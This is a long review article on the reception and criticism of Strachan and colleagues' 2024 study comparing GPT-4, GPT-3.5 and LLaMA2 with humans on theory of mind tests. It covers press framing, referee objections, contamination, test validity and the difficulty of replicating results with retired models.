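# Reception and criticism of James Strachan's 2024 comparison of GPT-4 and humans on theory of mind tests

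## What did the study find, and how did the press report it?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists often test it with short stories about two or three characters, followed by a question whose right answer depends on what one character thinks, which may differ from what is true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting the next word. They can answer questions about a story, so researchers can give them the same tests.

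*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models from two families with 1,907 people on five theory of mind tests. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 20 May 2024, when James Strachan, the first author, was a research fellow at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2. The main LLaMA2 results are for LLaMA2-70B, the largest of the three versions the researchers tried. GPT-4 matched or beat people on four tests and did badly on the fifth.

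Before the study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had argued in a preprint that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in models like ChatGPT, but other researchers had found that small changes to the test stories led the models to answer incorrectly. Few of the earlier studies had tested people under comparable conditions, which Strachan and his co-authors set out to do.

### The tests and the design

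In a false belief test, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the respondent is asked where the character will look for it. For example, Ben puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, Mia moves them to a shelf, and Ben comes back. To answer correctly that Ben will look in the drawer, the respondent has to set aside their own knowledge that the keys are on the shelf.

In the irony test, respondents must distinguish sincere remarks from ironic ones, such as saying it's a lovely day for a picnic while looking out at pouring rain. In the hinting test, a character makes an indirect request, such as "it sure is hot here", which may mean "please open the window". In the strange stories test, respondents must explain puzzling behaviour. For example, a boy who expects his sister to disbelieve him might truthfully tell her where the sweets are so that she looks somewhere else. The respondent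 has to explain why he told the truth.

The faux pas test needs more space, because so much of the argument about the study turns on it. A character says something hurtful without knowing a key fact, and the test asks whether the speaker knew it. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published exchange between the referees and the authors, contains one of the stories. Jill has bought new curtains and has just put them up when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them "horrible" and hopes aloud that Jill will get new ones. Four questions follow:

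1. Did somebody say something they should not have said? The right answer is yes in every story.
2. What did they say that they should not have said?
3. A comprehension question about the particular story.
4. Did Lisa know the curtains were new? The right answer is no in every story.

The main analysis scored only the fourth answer. The first and fourth questions are easy to confuse in a summary, and the difference matters because GPT-4 could recognise that a remark might be hurtful but had trouble with what the speaker knew. People agreed more about the curtains (92.16%) than about an apple pie story that the authors had first used as their illustration, where the human average was 78.40%.

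*Stunning AI discovery* (Dolan, 2024), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes how the researchers collected the data. They recruited native English speakers aged 18 to 70, with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia, through the online platform Prolific and divided them among the tests. Their scores were the human baseline. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. The models kept no memory between sessions, so the researchers treated each session as a new participant.

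In each session, the model received all the items of a test, as each person did. The researchers told the referees that they wanted to preserve the tests as psychologists had validated them, though the irony test was new and had not been validated. Stories from the published tests, or close copies of them, might have been in the models' training text, a problem known as contamination. The researchers therefore wrote extra stories with the same logic but different details, and GPT-4 again did well on all but the faux pas stories.

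### The results by test

The comparisons below, each against the human baseline, combine Dolan's account with the authors' letter to the referees.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Level with people, near the maximum | Level with people, near the maximum | No difference reported |
| Irony | Better | More variable than GPT-4 | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | Level | Worse |
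| Strange stories | Better | Level | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Close to zero, except on one story | Better |

LLaMA2-70B's pattern of results was nearly the reverse of GPT-4's. GPT-4 shared the top score on false belief, and both LLaMA2-70B and the human participants beat it on faux pas. GPT-4 was therefore not the best performer on all five types of task, although a short summary of the paper can easily give that impression.

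The models did much better than Cristina Becchio, a senior co-author and professor of cognitive neuroscience in Hamburg, had expected. She told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that she and her colleagues "were all convinced" before the study that the models would fail, particularly on the subtler tests. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the opening of the magazine's report.

### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

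A model that had missed the point of the curtains story would answer that yes, Lisa knew they were new. The GPT models hardly ever did this. Of the 349 answers that the researchers marked as errors, 2 were affirmative. The rest were noncommittal, along the lines of there not being enough information to tell. People almost never answered that way. (Taken literally the noncommittal answer is defensible, since the story doesn't state what Lisa knew, and one referee sympathised with it.)

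Strachan and his co-authors concluded that the models were "hyperconservative", meaning that they could make the inference but were too cautious to commit to it. They suggested that this might be a side effect of measures to reduce inaccurate or inappropriate output.

To check, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, rather than whether the speaker knew. GPT-4 scored perfectly on this version.

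That result alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The right answer in every faux pas story is that the speaker did not know, so a model that always picked "did not know" would get a perfect score without following any of the stories. Psychologists call it a Clever Hans effect when right answers come from a superficial cue or a fixed bias instead of the ability being tested. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. LLaMA2-70B's strong performance on the original question raised the same suspicion.

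The researchers then ran a further experiment, which provides their main evidence. For each story, they wrote three versions of the speaker's remark. One implied that the speaker didn't know, as in the original, one implied that the speaker did know, and one was neutral. They scored "didn't know" as −1, "knew" as +1 and an unsure answer as 0, then averaged the scores for each version. A model with a fixed bias should get about the same average on all three, while a model whose answers depend on the story should score below its neutral average when the remark implies ignorance and above it when the remark implies knowledge.

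Like people, the GPT models attributed ignorance more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, and less often in the version that implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also attributed ignorance more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, but its answers did not differ between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge. In their abstract, Strachan and colleagues call its superiority on faux pas "illusory, possibly reflecting a bias towards attributing ignorance". "Possibly" seems right, because a fixed bias can't fully explain why the model's answers differed between the faux pas and neutral versions.

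A referee questioned why caution would hold GPT-4 back on the faux pas test but not on the hinting test, which also requires a respondent to go beyond what the text states and on which GPT-4 did better than people. The authors replied that the hinting test prompts the respondent to speculate, whereas the faux pas question requires speculation and then a commitment to a conclusion. The reworded faux pas question fits that reply, since it too invites a best guess. But the cause of the caution remained a conjecture, because GPT-4's weights are not public and nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with a version that lacked the safety measures. The experiments support the conclusion that GPT-4 could pick out the likelier state of mind when the question asked for it.

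In a German press release carried by the science news service idw, Strachan described this as a difference between competence and performance. He said the GPT models were technically able to draw social inferences but did so less of their own accord because the inferences seemed too uncertain to them. That wording, which suggests the models feel something like doubt, is looser than the paper's, from which he and his co-authors had removed anthropomorphic language at a referee's request. He also called the work the first systematic investigation of theory of mind in large language models. This is hard to reconcile with the letter to the referees, which acknowledges that several earlier studies had compared a wider range of models. The study's comparison with people is a better claim to novelty.

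### Headlines and what stood beneath them

Apart from the word "stunning", Dolan's headline is accurate. It describes GPT-4 as "often" matching or surpassing people "in Theory of Mind tests", and GPT-4 did so on four of the five tests. The article is the fullest of the press accounts and includes the results for each test and the reworded question, but its account of the faux pas test has two faults. Dolan first takes GPT-4's low score as a sign of "notable weaknesses in integrating context to infer ignorance". The authors rejected that explanation, and the follow-up experiment that Dolan describes later in the article counts against it. He also reports LLaMA2-70B's success on the faux pas test without adding that the authors thought it illusory.

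The Spanish daily El País made the opposite choice. In *¿Puede el ChatGPT entender las emociones humanas?*, which the Ecuadorian site Primicias reprinted, Pascual reports that LLaMA2's success was illusory. The reprint doesn't explain GPT-4's difficulty with faux pas, so each article covers only half of the follow-up work.

The framing of the reprint is worse than its text. The headline asks whether ChatGPT can understand human emotions, and the line beneath it says the study found that the chatbot is capable of empathy with the person it is talking to. The researchers did not test this. Their models answered questions about characters in stories, and the answers that counted concerned what those characters knew, meant or intended. Euro Security's headline, *AI reliably recognises human moods* (2024), was even less accurate. No model had to read a live person's mood, and the faux pas results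 contradict the word "reliably". The article itself was more modest, reporting that two types of model could equal or surpass humans in "such tests". But it defined theory of mind as sensing how another person feels, and the headline follows from that definition.

MIT Technology Review also covered the paper. The Digital Speaker's *AI Outperforms Humans in Mental State Tests*, a short summary that refers readers to the magazine's article, lists "recognizing faux pas" among the tasks at which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 excelled. This is the clearest factual error in the coverage, because faux pas was the one test on which both models scored below people. The headline also omits this exception, although its second half is a question about whether the models "really understand us". The summary does include a useful warning from experts that the training data probably contained similar tests, an advantage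 that children don't have.

IEEE Spectrum chose its verb more carefully. In the opening reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, it called the models "surprisingly good at mimicking" a human trait, which leaves open whether they have it. The magazine also cited outside experts early in the article. Two of them, unnamed in that opening, advised readers to take the findings "with a grain of salt" and worried about "hype and panic in the public". Another warned against anthropomorphizing software.

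The named sceptic in the coverage was Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the artificial intelligence research institute of Spain's national research council. He told Pascual that AI performance tests are unreliable. He argued that a model that outscores people on a benchmark named after a general ability does not necessarily surpass them in that ability. He gave the example of reading comprehension tests, where a good mark does not show that the program understands what it reads. This criticism goes further than a call for caution, because it would apply even if every score in the paper were correct.

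Some of the shift from reporting test scores to claiming abilities can be traced to the abstract. Strachan and colleagues open it by defining theory of mind, in people, as "the ability to track other people's mental states". They conclude that the models "exhibit behaviour that is consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference in humans". Mentalistic inference means drawing conclusions about people's mental states from their behaviour. The conclusion compares the models' answers with what that process produces in people, and leaves open how the models arrive at them. A writer who says the study found GPT-4 tracking mental states is applying to the model a phrase that the abstract uses for people.

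Strachan's own remarks went beyond the wording of the abstract, which gave journalists some encouragement to do the same. He told Dolan that it was surprising to see the models "engage in such sophisticated social reasoning" without the bodily experience through which people develop. He also said that their sensitivity to mental states in stories about third parties resembles that of "high-performing humans".

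But in the same interview, he set out the limits more clearly than any of the headlines did. He said the tests rely on assumptions that are fair for people but inappropriate for language models, including the assumption "that the subject has a mind in the first place". He did not want to imply that the models reason as human minds do. The study had measured only performance, he said, and was "not suited to forming deep conclusions" about what goes on inside the models. He added that answering test questions in isolation is a small part of theory of mind, and that there was no evidence yet that the models could use such inferences to guide their dealings with people.

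## Do tests made for people measure theory of mind in a language model?

Psychologists had evidence that four of the five tests have construct validity for people, meaning that they measure the ability they are meant to measure. A test that is valid for people isn't necessarily valid for a program that may have read the test, the right answers and much of the commentary during training. The paper's referees disagreed about this problem before publication, and it recurs in most of the later academic criticism.

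### The referees' verdicts

Three referees assessed the first version of the paper, which covered only the GPT models. The review exchange published by Nature Human Behaviour lists Referees 1 and 3 as experts in GPT models and Referee 2 as an expert in theory of mind.

In one of two short comments, Referee 3 called the abstract "surprisingly lukewarm" and urged the authors to state that they had conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind in GPT-4. The published abstract doesn't go that far. Referee 1 liked the paper from the start but asked the authors to add an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and thought it "highly questionable" to rely on a faux pas test that penalises a noncommittal answer. Referee 1 praised the revised paper but agreed with Referee 2 that it does not support very general conclusions about models' mental abilities.

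Referee 2 opposed publication in both rounds. In the first, the referee said that the analysis would suit a good conference better than this journal, and criticized the paper for too little stress testing, too few models and frequent anthropomorphic wording. In October 2023 the editors told the authors to fully address the concerns about the test stories. The authors added three LLaMA2 models, altered false belief stories and new human data. Referee 2 found the manuscript stronger but still advised against publication. More stress tests with negative results had come out in the meantime, and the referee thought a major journal should not publish a "temporary snapshot" that did not address them. The editors accepted the paper anyway and did not explain why in their published letters.

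Referee 2, the only referee with listed expertise in theory of mind, wanted the paper rejected. That expertise doesn't make the objections right, but it is relevant because they were mostly about measurement.

### Memorised answers and new stories

Referee 2's central objection was contamination. Strachan's team had defended the published tests as valid and reliable, and the referee replied that they are, for four-year-olds who have not seen thousands of examples. If a teacher asks a child for 241 × 3728 and the child answers 898,448, that is good evidence that the child can multiply, because the child has probably never seen the question before. A machine whose training text contains 10,000 copies of the problem and its answer will also produce 898,448, but this is no evidence that it can multiply. If it then gets 361 × 1261 wrong, there is reason to doubt that it can.

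The worry that GPT-4 had seen such tests in training was realistic. *ToMBench* (2024), which introduced a set of theory of mind tests for language models, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo could write close copies of the Sally-Anne test, the best-known false belief story.

Strachan and his co-authors replied in part that GPT-4 had failed the faux pas test, so a model does not automatically pass published tests. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because they also argued that GPT-4 failed through excess caution, which could keep it from giving a memorised answer as easily as an inferred one.

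The better replies from Strachan and his colleagues were that they had used several tests, that they had written new stories, and that the irony test was not publicly available online. Strachan later told WIRED that the models' abilities go beyond repeating training data. The irony result is good evidence against simple recall, since GPT-4 beat people on items it is unlikely to have seen. But the irony test, which was the best protected against memorisation, was also the only one that psychologists had not validated as a measure of theory of mind.

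The new stories have a different weakness. Referee 2 pointed out that every new false belief story still followed one formula, in which X puts something in one place and leaves, Y moves it, and X comes back. A model that had learned to name the first place would get them all right. The authors mentioned this shortcut to Referee 1 as a reason for checking whether item order affected the scores. That check could detect a model picking up the pattern during a session, but not one that had learned it in training.

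Referee 2 offered a story that doesn't follow the usual formula. Anna leaves her purse with Beth. Two concert tickets are in the side pocket. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. After Anna comes back, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket, because she had put them there. This is a single example, and the referee guessed that psychologists who had read too many of these stories might get it wrong too.

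Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, ran a more systematic comparison using a program that generates stories from specified characters, places and key events and fills in the rest at random. When the specification matched the Sally-Anne story exactly, GPT-4 answered 100% of the questions correctly. It scored 75% when the stories were randomly generated but still had five events and a question about one character's belief. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 100% on the Sally-Anne version and 87% on the random stories.

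This is the closest thing to a direct test of new items with an old structure, and it suggests that the familiar structure helped GPT-4 a good deal. But a model that could only repeat the Sally-Anne answer would score below 75%. Memorisation also may not explain the whole drop, because random stories may be harder to follow for other reasons.

The question remains open with newer models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that GPT-5 made only one partial mistake on a set of older psychological tests. They also wrote new perturbations, small changes to a familiar story that alter the right answer, because the published ones might now be in the training text. No model fully solved two of the perturbation types. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu would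 see it on returning. Anthropic's Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and wrongly answered that Adu would look on the chest.

That looks like a model following a remembered script. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the story requires picturing the scene, though they admit they can't rule out learned patterns in all their tests. People in Strachan's sample also did badly on changes of this kind, where the character learns the truth only after returning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats failures on perturbed stories as a concrete example of the construct validity problem.

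The new items in Strachan's study answer the objection that GPT-4 had memorised particular stories, but not the broader objection that it had learned what this type of story looks like and where the answer usually is.

### A test with one right answer

Referee 2 also objected that the faux pas test rewards a fixed answer. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), which the referee recommended to the authors, describes the original version as ten stories that all contain a faux pas. None of the stories has a harmless remark instead, such as a guest saying he dislikes apple pie to hosts who have baked a cheesecake.

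To show the risk, the referee asked GPT-4 whether someone in "the story" had said something they should not have, without supplying a story. GPT-4 could answer only yes or no, and in 15 attempts it almost always said yes. It also nearly always said yes when asked, again without a story, whether it was more likely that a character knew a certain fact.

The authors answered this version of the objection well. A habit of saying yes would have lowered GPT-4's score on the question they counted. It also could not explain the success on the reworded question, which can't be answered with yes or no. The referee had seen only half of that question because of a misprint in a figure. The authors accepted that a habit of answering "did not know" was a real risk, so they ran the experiment with three versions of each remark. Each person or model session received a single question, so earlier answers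 could not influence later ones.

GPT-4, unlike LLaMA2-70B, shifted its answers in both directions, so a fixed preference for "did not know" cannot explain its success. The experiment does not show how GPT-4 used the remark. If Lisa mentioned "your new curtains", the word "new" would reveal that she knew they were new, and a model could link such wording to knowledge without working out anything else about Lisa's state of mind. People use verbal cues too, but they can also manage without them.

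In their reply to Referee 3, Strachan and his colleagues wrote that the new versions "rule out a Clever Hans-type effect in GPT-4". That claim is too broad, because the new versions ruled out only one such effect on one test.

The follow-up also raises a question about the rest of the study. Strachan and his colleagues concluded that the standard faux pas score reflected caution in GPT-4 and possibly a bias in LLaMA2-70B, so it was a poor measure of theory of mind in both. They investigated because GPT-4 had scored surprisingly low and LLaMA2-70B surprisingly high. They did not examine GPT-4's good results on the other tests as closely, apart from altering the false belief stories.

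### Matching answers and matching computation

*Nature Human Behaviour* does not appear to have published a formal comment on the paper, and the later criticism comes from work on the wider field. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether the models have theory of mind partly because some take this to mean giving the answers people give, while others take it to mean reaching those answers by the same kind of computation.

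They too use multiplication as an illustration. A program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, so whether it "can multiply" depends on whether the question is about its answers or how it reaches them. They place Strachan's paper among the positive findings, which mostly show that models match human answers. The negative findings mostly come from altered stories designed to show that models reach their answers differently from humans, so both sets of findings can be correct.

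A test can be valid for people but not for machines. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot on its own body. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's passing would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for children.

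Hu and her co-authors want researchers to focus on computation, but psychologists don't agree on what people compute. People may apply a theory of how minds produce actions, simulate the other person's decision using their own decision-making, or read mental states more directly from observable features. Until psychologists settle this, researchers can't say exactly what a model would have to match.

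Strachan and his co-authors tried to stay out of this dispute. When they removed anthropomorphic wording, they specified that "inference" meant any reasoning that derives conclusions from a set of premises, not the processes by which living things work out hidden states of their surroundings. This claim is more modest, but it is still about process. A lookup table doesn't derive conclusions from premises, so Referee 2's objection applies to this definition too.

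Harder tests can underestimate a model's theory of mind. A model that fails a story about a transparent bag may be unable to update a character's belief, or it may not have understood that the character can see what is inside. Strachan and his colleagues made this point about the altered false belief stories. Referee 2 replied that the original stories also depend on physical knowledge, such as knowing that Sally can't see into a room she has left.

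Getachew and Saparov found a way to separate reasoning about beliefs from following a story. They asked models where one character thinks a second character thinks a third one is, and then asked a question that had the same answer but mentioned only events. GPT-4 and several newer models did much better on the question about events, so trouble following the story can't fully explain their mistakes on the belief question. Some of the gap may still come from the belief question's more convoluted wording.

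### Two equivalent worlds

Researchers can also examine validity without first settling what people compute. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends an approach that psychologists developed in the 1950s. Researchers set out how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks, then check whether the scores follow that pattern. Freiesleben says that researchers testing language models have largely ignored such standards. Under this approach, the near reversal of GPT-4's and LLaMA2-70B's results across the five tests suggests that the scores did not reflect a single ability.

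Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, cite Strachan's paper as an example of work that borrows methods from developmental psychology, and question whether such tests are useful for language models. They argue that a theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, so it should give matching results in situations that differ only on the surface, whether or not those results resemble a person's.

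They built two such situations. In ContainerWorld, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit, and GPT-4o has to predict which container the character will open. In MovieWorld, two film screenings replace the containers, and action and romance replace the fruit. One screening starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, so the less convenient option requires a longer wait instead of a walk. The researchers ran every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, 243 in each world.

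Within each world, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that took beliefs, desires and costs into account. Muchovej and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers in one world to predict its answers in the other. They expected correlations close to 1, the value for a perfect match, but the correlations were lower.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
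| --- | --- |
| The character's action | .48 |
| The character's beliefs | .78 |
| The character's desires | .18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 |

The result for beliefs is fairly good, and GPT-4 also did best on false belief in Strachan's study. The result for desires is very poor. But the two worlds are less alike than the design requires. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance film. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. A person might sensibly make different predictions in the two worlds, and the researchers report no human correlations for comparison.

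Their last experiment avoids this problem because it stays within one world at a time. If GPT-4o infers from an action that the character likes oranges, it should predict the same action when given that desire. It often fell short of the near-perfect consistency score the researchers required, even under their more lenient scoring. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", which is a stronger claim than missing that threshold can support. The inconsistency is still better evidence against a single causal model than the comparison between worlds.

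Muchovej and her co-authors tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas Strachan's team had tested the earlier GPT-4. Muchovej's team expects other language models to behave similarly but did not check. Their experiments show how a model can agree with human judgements on a simple task without the consistency that a theory of mind should bring. Strachan's tests were not designed to detect such a lack of consistency.

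## Was the comparison with people fair, and can it be repeated?

On some items, many of the people Strachan's team tested disagreed with the official answer, so a single human baseline makes the data look tidier than they are. The comparison is also hard to repeat, because OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of GPT-4.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Referee 1's doubts about the faux pas test came from the apple pie story, in which Uncle Tom says he dislikes apple pie when someone has made one. The official answer is that Tom did not know what kind of pie it was. The referee, like GPT-4, wasn't sure. Tom might have assumed that the others remembered his dislike, the referee suggested, and much the same thing had happened to someone close to the referee with a banana cake.

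The human average on this story was the second lowest of any item, so the authors switched to the curtains story as their example. In the letter published by Nature Human Behaviour, they said they had also added a breakdown of scores by item. They described no change to the scoring.

Nothing in the apple pie story settles what Tom knew. The official answer is correct only in that the test's designers chose it and most people share it. That is a reasonable standard when 92% of people agree, as they did about the curtains, but it is odd to call every other answer a mistake when more than a fifth of people disagree.

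Still, the people who missed the item probably didn't answer as GPT-4 did. People almost never gave noncommittal answers, so most of those who missed it presumably said that Tom did know. The disagreement among people makes GPT-4's caution look more reasonable but not humanlike.

Disagreement among people also affects the high scores, because anyone who always gives the official answer will beat the human average on items where people split. LLaMA2-70B did this on the faux pas test, and the authors suspected that its perfect score was illusory. A better-than-human score may therefore simply mean that a model matched the answer key more consistently than people did.

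A balanced test would reduce this problem. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the faux pas test with 20 stories, 10 of which contain a faux pas. A respondent who reports a faux pas in every story would get half the stories wrong.

The researchers took a useful precaution by giving people the newly written stories as well as the published ones. If GPT-4 had done worse on the new stories, they could have checked whether those stories were harder. People did slightly better on the new faux pas and hinting stories, but the researchers judged the differences too small to change their conclusions.

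### Fifteen altered stories and 750 people

Testing people as well as models mattered most in the dispute over perturbations. In 2023 the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman published small changes to false belief stories that made the models of the time fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes one of them. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original story but failed to recognise that the character would now believe the bag held popcorn.

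Ullman wrote that such changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" (theory of mind). Strachan and his co-authors pointed out that this was an untested assumption. They took four of Ullman's changes to the story about a moved object and applied them to three different stories. They gave the resulting 15 items to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and 750 people. Each person answered one item, so each item had 50 human answers.

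The models did poorly, as Ullman had found. People also didn't give the answer Ullman expected on half of the items, those where the character could learn the truth only after returning. In these items the reader has to judge whether the character notices the object before starting to look for it, and people may reasonably differ on that.

The authors concluded that researchers must test altered stories on people rather than rely on what people "ought to" find trivial. Ullman seems to have accepted the point, since he, Hu and their colleagues cite this experiment and recommend measuring human performance whenever possible.

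They also show how wording can mislead a reader. One version of the popcorn story adds that the character cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Someone watching the scene would hardly think about this, but a reader can take it as a hint that the character can judge the contents only by the label.

Caution can also be the right response to an altered story. In one by de Haan and colleagues, Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a sign that gives the direction, but he can't read. One of the questions is which way he will turn. The story gives no basis for an answer, so "there is no way to tell" is presumably the best reply, although the faux pas test penalises such replies. Without human answers to both stories, it is hard to say where a model is too cautious.

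Referee 2 found the human data unpersuasive. The models had done much worse than people, and the referee thought this counted against the idea that the models have theory of mind. In the referee's multiplication example, pointing out that people get sums wrong too would not defend the machine. The referee also asked whether people and models made the same mistakes, and complained that the paper avoided the whole issue.

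The authors agreed that the question was important but answered it with their faux pas experiments, which explain errors on a different test. Their reply does not compare the wrong answers that people and models gave to the 15 altered stories.

Both sides were partly right. The human data show that half the items were poor tests of what people find obvious. But if the models did much worse than people overall, they must have failed some items that people passed, and bad items can't explain those failures.

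### Different mistakes on upside-down faces

Several of the same researchers later compared human and model errors directly, using photographs instead of stories. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*. In the test, the respondent sees the eye region of a face and picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The researchers showed the faces both upright and upside down, and gave an older version of the test to 51 people and a newer one to 400.

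GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces and worse on inverted ones. On the older test, inverting the faces reduced accuracy by about 15% for people and more than 50% for GPT-4o. On the newer test, GPT-4o's accuracy on inverted faces fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Memorised answers can't explain its success on the newer test's upright faces, because that test came out in April 2024 and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

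GPT-4o also made different mistakes from people. When people misread a "threatening" look, they tended to choose "angry", whether the face was upright or inverted. GPT-4o also chose "angry" when it got the upright face wrong, but when the face was inverted it systematically chose "scared", the mistake people were least likely to make.

This supports Referee 2's general suspicion that a good score on familiar material can hide a different pattern of errors on unfamiliar material. But it is weak evidence about belief stories, because GPT-4o may have had trouble seeing the faces rather than working out mental states. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had seen few upside-down faces in training, and OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images.

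The researchers also found that GPT-4o repeated its own mistakes far more consistently than people repeated each other's. This finding is less informative because they compared 200 runs of one model with 200 different people for each orientation, and different people naturally vary more. The gap remained when they drew human samples with the same average and spread of scores as GPT-4o, but those samples still consisted of different people. A closer comparison would be with one person who took the test many times.

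The scoring rules were also more lenient toward the model than in the earlier study. GPT-4o sometimes replied that it couldn't tell the emotion from the eyes alone, whereas people had to click one of the four words. The researchers recorded the model's noncommittal replies as missing, and they discarded and repeated the few runs that contained nothing else. Strachan's team had counted noncommittal answers in the faux pas test as errors. Each rule is defensible, but the choice between them can change how a model compares with people.

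*Computers in Human Behavior* published the study in August 2026. The published abstract keeps the main results but no longer mentions the preprint's finding that GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on others, a difference the human participants did not show.

### How many participants is one model?

In the main study, Strachan's team treated 15 sessions with GPT-4 as 15 participants. Lin (2026) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that repeated sessions show how much one model's answers vary, but are not a sample of language models, just as one person's repeated answers are not a sample of people. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as a description of those models only. The five models the team tested were not really independent, since two were GPT models and three were different sizes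 of LLaMA2.

Lin also argues that researchers must show measurement invariance before comparing average scores between people and models, meaning that the same level of the underlying ability produces the same score in both groups. The faux pas test almost certainly fails this condition, because GPT-4 lost marks through caution and people rarely did. Lin praises the follow-up work for uncovering this. The original gap between GPT-4 and people on faux pas therefore doesn't measure a gap in theory of mind, and researchers would need similar checks before drawing strong conclusions from GPT-4's lead on the other tests.

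### A closed model that changed and then disappeared

Referee 1 considered replication a major weakness of the first version. GPT-4 was a closed model, and OpenAI kept changing it. If another team reran the tests and got different results, nobody could tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed. The referee said the authors could either add an open-weight model or admit the weakness.

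Strachan's team added the three LLaMA2 models, and other researchers can rerun that part of the study on the same versions. But the team conceded that this did not entirely solve the problem of repeatability, since GPT-4 showed patterns that other models did not share. Researchers therefore could not check GPT-4's results by repeating LLaMA2-70B's.

GPT-4 may even have changed during the study, so the model that did badly on faux pas may not be the one that passed the later check. Strachan's team used the chat versions of the GPT models. They collected their first data before the referees reported in October 2023, and ran the altered stories and the three-version faux pas experiment afterwards. In *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter says that ChatGPT had replaced the original GPT-4 with a "turbo" version by November 2023. A forum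 comment is weak evidence, but Lin cites research that found substantial differences in performance between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

Outside researchers can no longer routinely repeat the comparison with GPT-4. The model left ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, though programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the March 2023 version shut down on 26 March 2026 and the June 2023 version was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns. The company says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a retired model.

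Newer studies face the same problem. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with people in strategic games. The researchers recorded the exact version of GPT-5 they used, but OpenAI is due to withdraw that version about four months after the paper appeared.

| Study | OpenAI model | Shutdown date in the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
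| Strachan and colleagues, five tests | GPT-4, 2023 | 26 March or 23 October 2026, depending on the version |
| Muchovej and colleagues, two worlds | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
| Sohail and colleagues, games | GPT-5, August 2025 version | 11 December 2026 |
| Strachan and colleagues, eyes | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 14 January 2027 |

Lin advises researchers to use the API rather than a chat website, to record the exact version, settings and date, and to archive the prompts and raw answers. A general name such as "GPT-4" is not enough, because providers update models without notice. The eyes study followed much of this guidance by reporting the version, settings and testing dates. These steps let others check the original analysis even after the model is no longer available.

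Strachan's team put the test items and scored answers from the main study in a public repository, which helps anyone recheck the analysis. But later models could now be trained on the new stories, which were written partly to avoid contamination.

Hu and colleagues describe a related risk that they call "training away". The owner of a closed model can train it on the items it failed, including items that researchers submitted through the API. The model's score then rises even though it solves such problems the same way as before. Writing new items doesn't solve this, because the owner can train on those too. They propose testing open models, which stay fixed.

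### What newer models score

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all five tests on a newer model. The evidence comes from related tests, and some of it conflicts with the original results. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 scored 60% on a children's version of the faux pas test, against around 90% for people, which fits the weakness Strachan's team found. But it also lists irony and sarcasm among GPT-4's remaining difficulties, whereas GPT-4 outscored people on irony in Strachan's study.

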